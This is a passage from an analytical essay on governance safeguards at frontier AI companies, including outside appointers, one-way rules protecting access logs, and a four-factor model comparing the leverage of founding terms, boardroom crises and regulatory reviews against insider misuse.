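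**Rotating outside appointers** could repair that kind of mistake. A scientific academy might fill one seat and a panel of retired judges the next, so a weak director could not choose an equally weak successor. The founder would have to win over several institutions, though a government might find them easier to pressure. But directors who expect to leave after a year are unlikely to feel like owners. Research cited in the Harvard chapter suggests that foundation-owned companies do well when foundation directors think of themselves almost as owners while keeping some distance from management, so staggered terms of several years would probably work better.

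**A one-way rule** might let a simple majority of the board add a safeguard, but require the trust's consent and six months' notice to remove it. The founder could not then lawfully switch off the access logs without warning. But it is hard to decide which changes add a safeguard. A founder could propose restricting a dangerous model to five people as a security measure, when the real effect would be to give those five exclusive access. The rule should therefore treat any cut in the number of independent people who can inspect a model's use as removing a safeguard.

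The stockholder majority needed to override the trustees of Anthropic's trust was also designed to rise over time. Morley and colleagues explain that this reflects growing experience and a greater need for commitment as the technology becomes more powerful. But the threshold rises whether the trustees perform well or badly. It is safer to entrench particular safeguards, such as access logs and outside audits, than to entrench the people who oversee them.

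For this founder, the most promising combination is to have outside appointers choose most of the directors and a one-way rule protect the logs. The founder could keep enough votes to block a sale of the company, but not enough to replace the directors investigating the misuse. A time limit would still be useful as a safeguard against heirs. Even with these protections, the director in the example has to find out about the misuse before the election.

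## Does founding offer more leverage than later moments?

The basic case for acting early is that founders are more likely to accept limits before they want to break them. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay from a venture capital fund, advises founders who want their mission to survive that "the window is early, while control is cheap to give up". Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, has urged AI companies to adopt new forms of oversight before investor pressure makes that too hard, according to Snappr News' *Eric Ries Warns of a Looming AI Governance Crisis*.

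Others are more doubtful. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) argues that structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's are fragile, too costly for most start-ups, and a poor benchmark for public policy. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems but advises most people not to work on it directly yet, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

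The case for early action depends on four premises: governance terms are easiest to set before the company has money and power, they last, they bind insiders when it matters, and later chances to shape governance are fewer or weaker.

### Are terms cheapest at the start?

People are more willing to share power when they don't know who will end up with it. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two rival countries, each with an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. If they value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth the same to them as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an even split, which gives each 5,000. A country that puts its chance of winning above about 92% would prefer the gamble.

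The same reasoning could apply to companies. Co-founders who don't know which of them will be in charge in ten years all have a reason to limit that person's power. Once one of them is in charge, that person will have much less reason to accept limits. A charter is also easier to enforce than a treaty, because a court can hold the person in charge to it.

Investors can limit founders' leverage, even at the start. Weiss points out that venture capital funds pay a young company in stages and can demand changes before each payment. A fund that gives up some control will want cheaper shares in return, or it may instead invest in one of the dozens of other companies it is considering. "Celebrity" start-ups have more freedom. Anthropic's early funding rounds, for example, were ten to twenty times the usual size. OpenAI began with similar appeal, but its investors gained bargaining power as it needed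 more money.

The premise that founding offers more leverage than later moments holds best for founders whom investors are competing to fund, who are also the most likely to build a frontier company. An unknown founder may find it easier to negotiate unusual terms after a first success.

### Do early terms last?

OpenAI's choice of legal form has lasted well. Fried and Reiter note that the company tried to curb its guardians' power in 2025 but found this difficult because it had begun as a nonprofit under state supervision. Listed companies also rarely remove their takeover defences.

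Takeover defences protect the people in charge, who have little reason to remove them. Terms that restrict those people have survived less often. Of eight early terms at OpenAI, three survived, two became weaker and three disappeared. Musk's xAI dropped its public-benefit status within about a year.

Variant describes two other ways to lose a safeguard. Ben & Jerry's independent directors kept their formal powers for 25 years. When Unilever spun off its ice-cream business in 2025, the new company, Magnum, decided that they no longer qualified for the board and removed them. No charter change was needed at Inflection, an AI company with PBC status. Microsoft hired away the chief executive and most of the staff in 2024, leaving few people to pursue the company's public purpose.

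### Do they bind insiders when it matters?

TIME pointed out that OpenAI's board could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 only because of an unusual structure he had helped design. Even so, he returned within five days.

Weiss shows why even directors who care only about the public may give in to pressure. Suppose an investor will cut off a company's funding unless it releases a product immediately, without a safety feature that would add 10 to the product's value to society. If the product is worth 5 without the feature and 15 with it, the directors will release it without the feature, and society will lose 10, because the alternative is to close the company and get nothing. If the product would instead do 15 of harm without the feature and 5 with it, the directors would not release it either way, so the threat has no effect.

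Serious insider misuse is more like the harmful product. A chief executive who threatens to leave unless the directors overlook a rigged election is asking them to accept a harm far greater than the loss of the company. If the directors know what is happening, they should refuse.

The model assumes, however, that closing the company ends the harm. Fried and Reiter quote an OpenAI director who said during the 2023 crisis that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". But OpenAI's staff could have continued their work at Microsoft. Founding terms give directors the strongest position when the misuse is flagrant and insiders cannot easily continue it elsewhere.

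### Are later chances fewer or weaker?

In 2025, on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that there were few effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. The attorneys general have since preserved nonprofit control at OpenAI, and several states have passed AI safety laws. But those laws don't change who controls the companies, and the lawsuits that might do so are unresolved.

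Later reformers have the big advantage of knowing which companies matter. A government that wants to buy a company's AI can also set conditions. Davidson and colleagues think contracts between companies and governments are particularly promising because they are fairly practical and could address much of the risk. They want these contracts to let either side veto especially dangerous projects. A chief executive could not cancel this veto right alone, whatever the company's charter allowed.

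Davidson and colleagues argue that protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup, which may be many years after a company's founding. Davidson told AXRP that automating a government or an army will build in a choice about whom the AI supports in a crisis. A company that replaces its staff with AI makes a similar choice, which could matter more than anything in its original charter.

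This is the weakest of the four premises. Later chances to change governance have been rare and often disappointing, but some of the most useful ones may still come.

### Comparing three moments with numbers

The leverage of a moment can be defined as the product of four factors:

- **chance of winning:** the probability that someone who seeks a change gets it
- **size:** how much of the power to appoint, overrule or remove leaders the change gives to independent people, from 0 to 1
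- **survival:** the probability that the change is still in force when someone needs it
- **bearing:** how far that shift in power would reduce insider misuse, from 0 for no effect to 1 for complete prevention

The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates. The founding row assumes the founders are open to persuasion. The review row assumes the company has a charitable parent, as OpenAI does.

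| Moment | Chance of winning | Size | Survival | Bearing | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.060 |
| Boardroom crisis | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| Regulator's review | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.045 |

Founding ranks first even though its terms have a low chance of surviving until they are needed. The survival figures assume that founding terms must last ten years, while terms from a crisis or review must last only three. If a term has an 11% chance of disappearing each year, it has about a 31% chance of lasting ten years and a 70% chance of lasting three. The survival figure for crisis terms is lower than the one for review terms because people who settle a dispute in a few days are more likely to leave gaps in the terms.

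The factors multiply, so the ranking depends most on the one with the widest plausible range, which is survival. If the yearly risk of losing a term is 5%, founding scores about 0.12 and the review 0.055. At 15% they are roughly level, and at 20% the review scores 0.033 and founding 0.021. Most takeover defences have lasted much longer than xAI's public-benefit status, so the actual risk could be anywhere in this range or outside it.

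The factors also affect one another. Founders are less likely to agree to a safeguard that transfers more power, and insiders have more reason to attack one that actually restrains them. Strengthening a safeguard may therefore make it less likely to be adopted or to survive.

Bearing can also be negative. A founder who wants permanent control might have a 0.9 chance of getting it, with a size of 0.8 (here, the power taken away from independent people), survival of 0.9 and bearing of −0.5. Multiplying these gives −0.32, which is more than five times as large as the safeguard's score and in the wrong direction. The early period gives the most leverage to whoever controls the company, who may not want safeguards.

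### What counts as founding

"Founding" can't mean only incorporation, because many important terms came later. OpenAI's profit cap, the shares held by Anthropic's trust and Musk's veto over his own dismissal at SpaceX all appeared years after the companies started.

A company's stock market listing is usually too late to influence its governance. By then, the founders may have enough votes or bargaining power to write their own terms, and a new investor who objects can do little except refuse to buy. Musk and the founders of Anthropic both had stronger control after their companies listed than they had a few years earlier.

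The first large outside investment is a better dividing line. Until then, the founders can usually settle terms among themselves, but afterwards they may need the consent of investors who have paid for particular rights and will want something in return for giving them up. OpenAI introduced its profit cap when it first sold stakes to investors, and Anthropic mentioned an early version of its trust in the documents for its Series A round.

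Legal form is an exception, because choosing to be a charity is easiest at incorporation, when founders have little to give away. Patagonia's founder transferred the clothing company to a trust and a nonprofit decades after starting it, but he had never taken outside money, as Variant notes, so there were no investors to block the transfer.

Founders can also agree on a safeguard early and bring it into force later. Variant recommends that they start with a charter clause requiring a larger majority to change the mission. A mission veto or foundation control could then take effect at a fixed milestone, such as a funding round, a new level of AI capability or a stock market listing. This would let a start-up raise its first money on fairly ordinary terms.

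Variant borrows this idea from cryptocurrency projects that promised to hand control to their users in stages. It admits the results were mixed, with a few large holders often keeping most of the votes. Anthropic's trust, which gained its board seats in stages, was slow to fill them. A delayed safeguard is safer if it takes effect automatically and the charter provides for someone else to fill any seat the trustees leave empty.

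### How early terms create later leverage

Founding terms often determine who can intervene later. Attorneys general could intervene at OpenAI and Hershey because the founders had chosen a charitable form, whereas DeepMind's founders kept no enforceable right when they sold to Google. At Anthropic, the trust's directors could probably have demanded something in return for approving the founders' special shares in 2026.

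The review's 0.4 chance of winning in the table depends on the charitable parent. If the chance were only 0.05 without one, the review's leverage would fall from 0.045 to less than 0.006. By choosing a charity, the founders would then add about 0.039 to the leverage of a later review, on top of whatever their other terms achieve, provided the charity still has control when the review comes. The founding and the review are complements here. Neither would produce that 0.039 alone, so it makes little sense to credit it to just one of them.

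Later action can also preserve early terms, as when the attorneys general helped keep OpenAI under nonprofit control. Transform Finance's *Governance is a Design Problem* argues that sound structures routinely fail because nobody inside the organisation has the mandate or knowledge to protect them under pressure.

Later laws can override founding terms. California's AI safety law applies regardless of a company's charter. If a law required every frontier company to have an independent board that its chief executive could not replace, the founders' original choices would matter much less.

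### Who can act early, and how much they know

At the start, founders have the most influence over the terms that will later restrict them. They choose the legal form and the first directors, and can usually reject a safeguard they dislike. Outsiders have to persuade them, since regulators and campaigners may not be paying attention to a company with five employees.

**First investors** can make a safeguard a condition of their investment, but they can also weaken one. According to Fried and Reiter, Anthropic's charter before its listing said that some board decisions might need the approval of a particular investor-elected director or at least 61% of all directors. The trust's four of seven seats came to 57%. An unpublished agreement listed these decisions, so outsiders could not tell how much the trust's majority could do alone.

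Lawyers have influence because founders rarely write a charter from scratch. Weiss cites a finding that 85% of start-up charters filed in 2022 used a model form from the National Venture Capital Association. A good optional clause in that form could reach thousands of companies. Lawyers already know how to make terms hard to change, but rarely do so for a company's mission. Variant cites a study of 19 listed public benefit corporations in which only four required a special majority to weaken their public purpose, though most of the others required one to change other parts of their charters.

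Early staff can ask about control of the company before they accept a job. A researcher with several offers may have bargaining power at that point, and could ask to see the stockholder agreements as well as the charter. Someone with fewer offers will find it harder to insist.

Everyone who tries to shape a company's governance at its founding has to make decisions with little information. Weiss argues that before a company has a product, outsiders cannot observe or check the risks of its future technology. OpenAI's founders did not foresee how much money the company would need. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* warns that early deals let people make commitments with enormous consequences before they are wise enough to do so. It suggests requiring people to show that they understand the terms, limiting how much they can stake, and providing a way to cancel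 deals that were clearly misconceived from the start.

This makes it hard to follow Variant's advice to write a mission specific enough for a court to enforce, such as a promise to release frontier models only after they pass a named safety evaluation. A test named in the first year could be useless by the fifth. Founders could instead fix who chooses the test, what records that person may inspect and who can stop a release if a model fails. A court could enforce those terms without anyone having to predict how the technology will develop.

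### Companies that do not exist yet

The four-factor comparison assumes that the company will build AI powerful enough to be worth misusing. A new start-up may never do so, and its chances are lower if advanced AI arrives soon. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years.

Suppose a new company needs five years to reach the frontier and has a 5% chance of getting there. If AI capable of enabling a coup has a 10% chance of arriving each year, there is a 59% chance that it will not arrive within those five years. At 30% a year, the chance is only 17%. With the same illustrative numbers as before, the leverage of the start-up's founding falls from 0.060 to about 0.0018 in the slower case and 0.0005 in the faster one. A review of an existing leader, at 0.045, would have about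 25 times as much leverage as the founding in the slower case and 90 times as much in the faster one.

That is a strong reason to concentrate on existing companies if advanced AI is close. A company that arrives second could still matter, since misuse remains possible after the first dangerous system appears, but it would have less influence on the outcome. Changing a model charter might still be worthwhile because it could reach many founders at once with little effort.

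For a company already close to the frontier, however, short forecasts mean that safeguards are more likely to last as long as they are needed. If the yearly risk of failure is 11%, their chance of surviving is 56% over five years, compared with 31% over ten. New safeguards introduced through a funding round, a merger or a government contract also have less time to decay.

The start-ups most worth approaching are those whose founders could reach the frontier unusually quickly. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, founded after he left OpenAI, is one candidate. Weiss notes that the company publicly claims its business model protects safety and security from short-term commercial pressure, but that claim contains no information about who could remove Sutskever.
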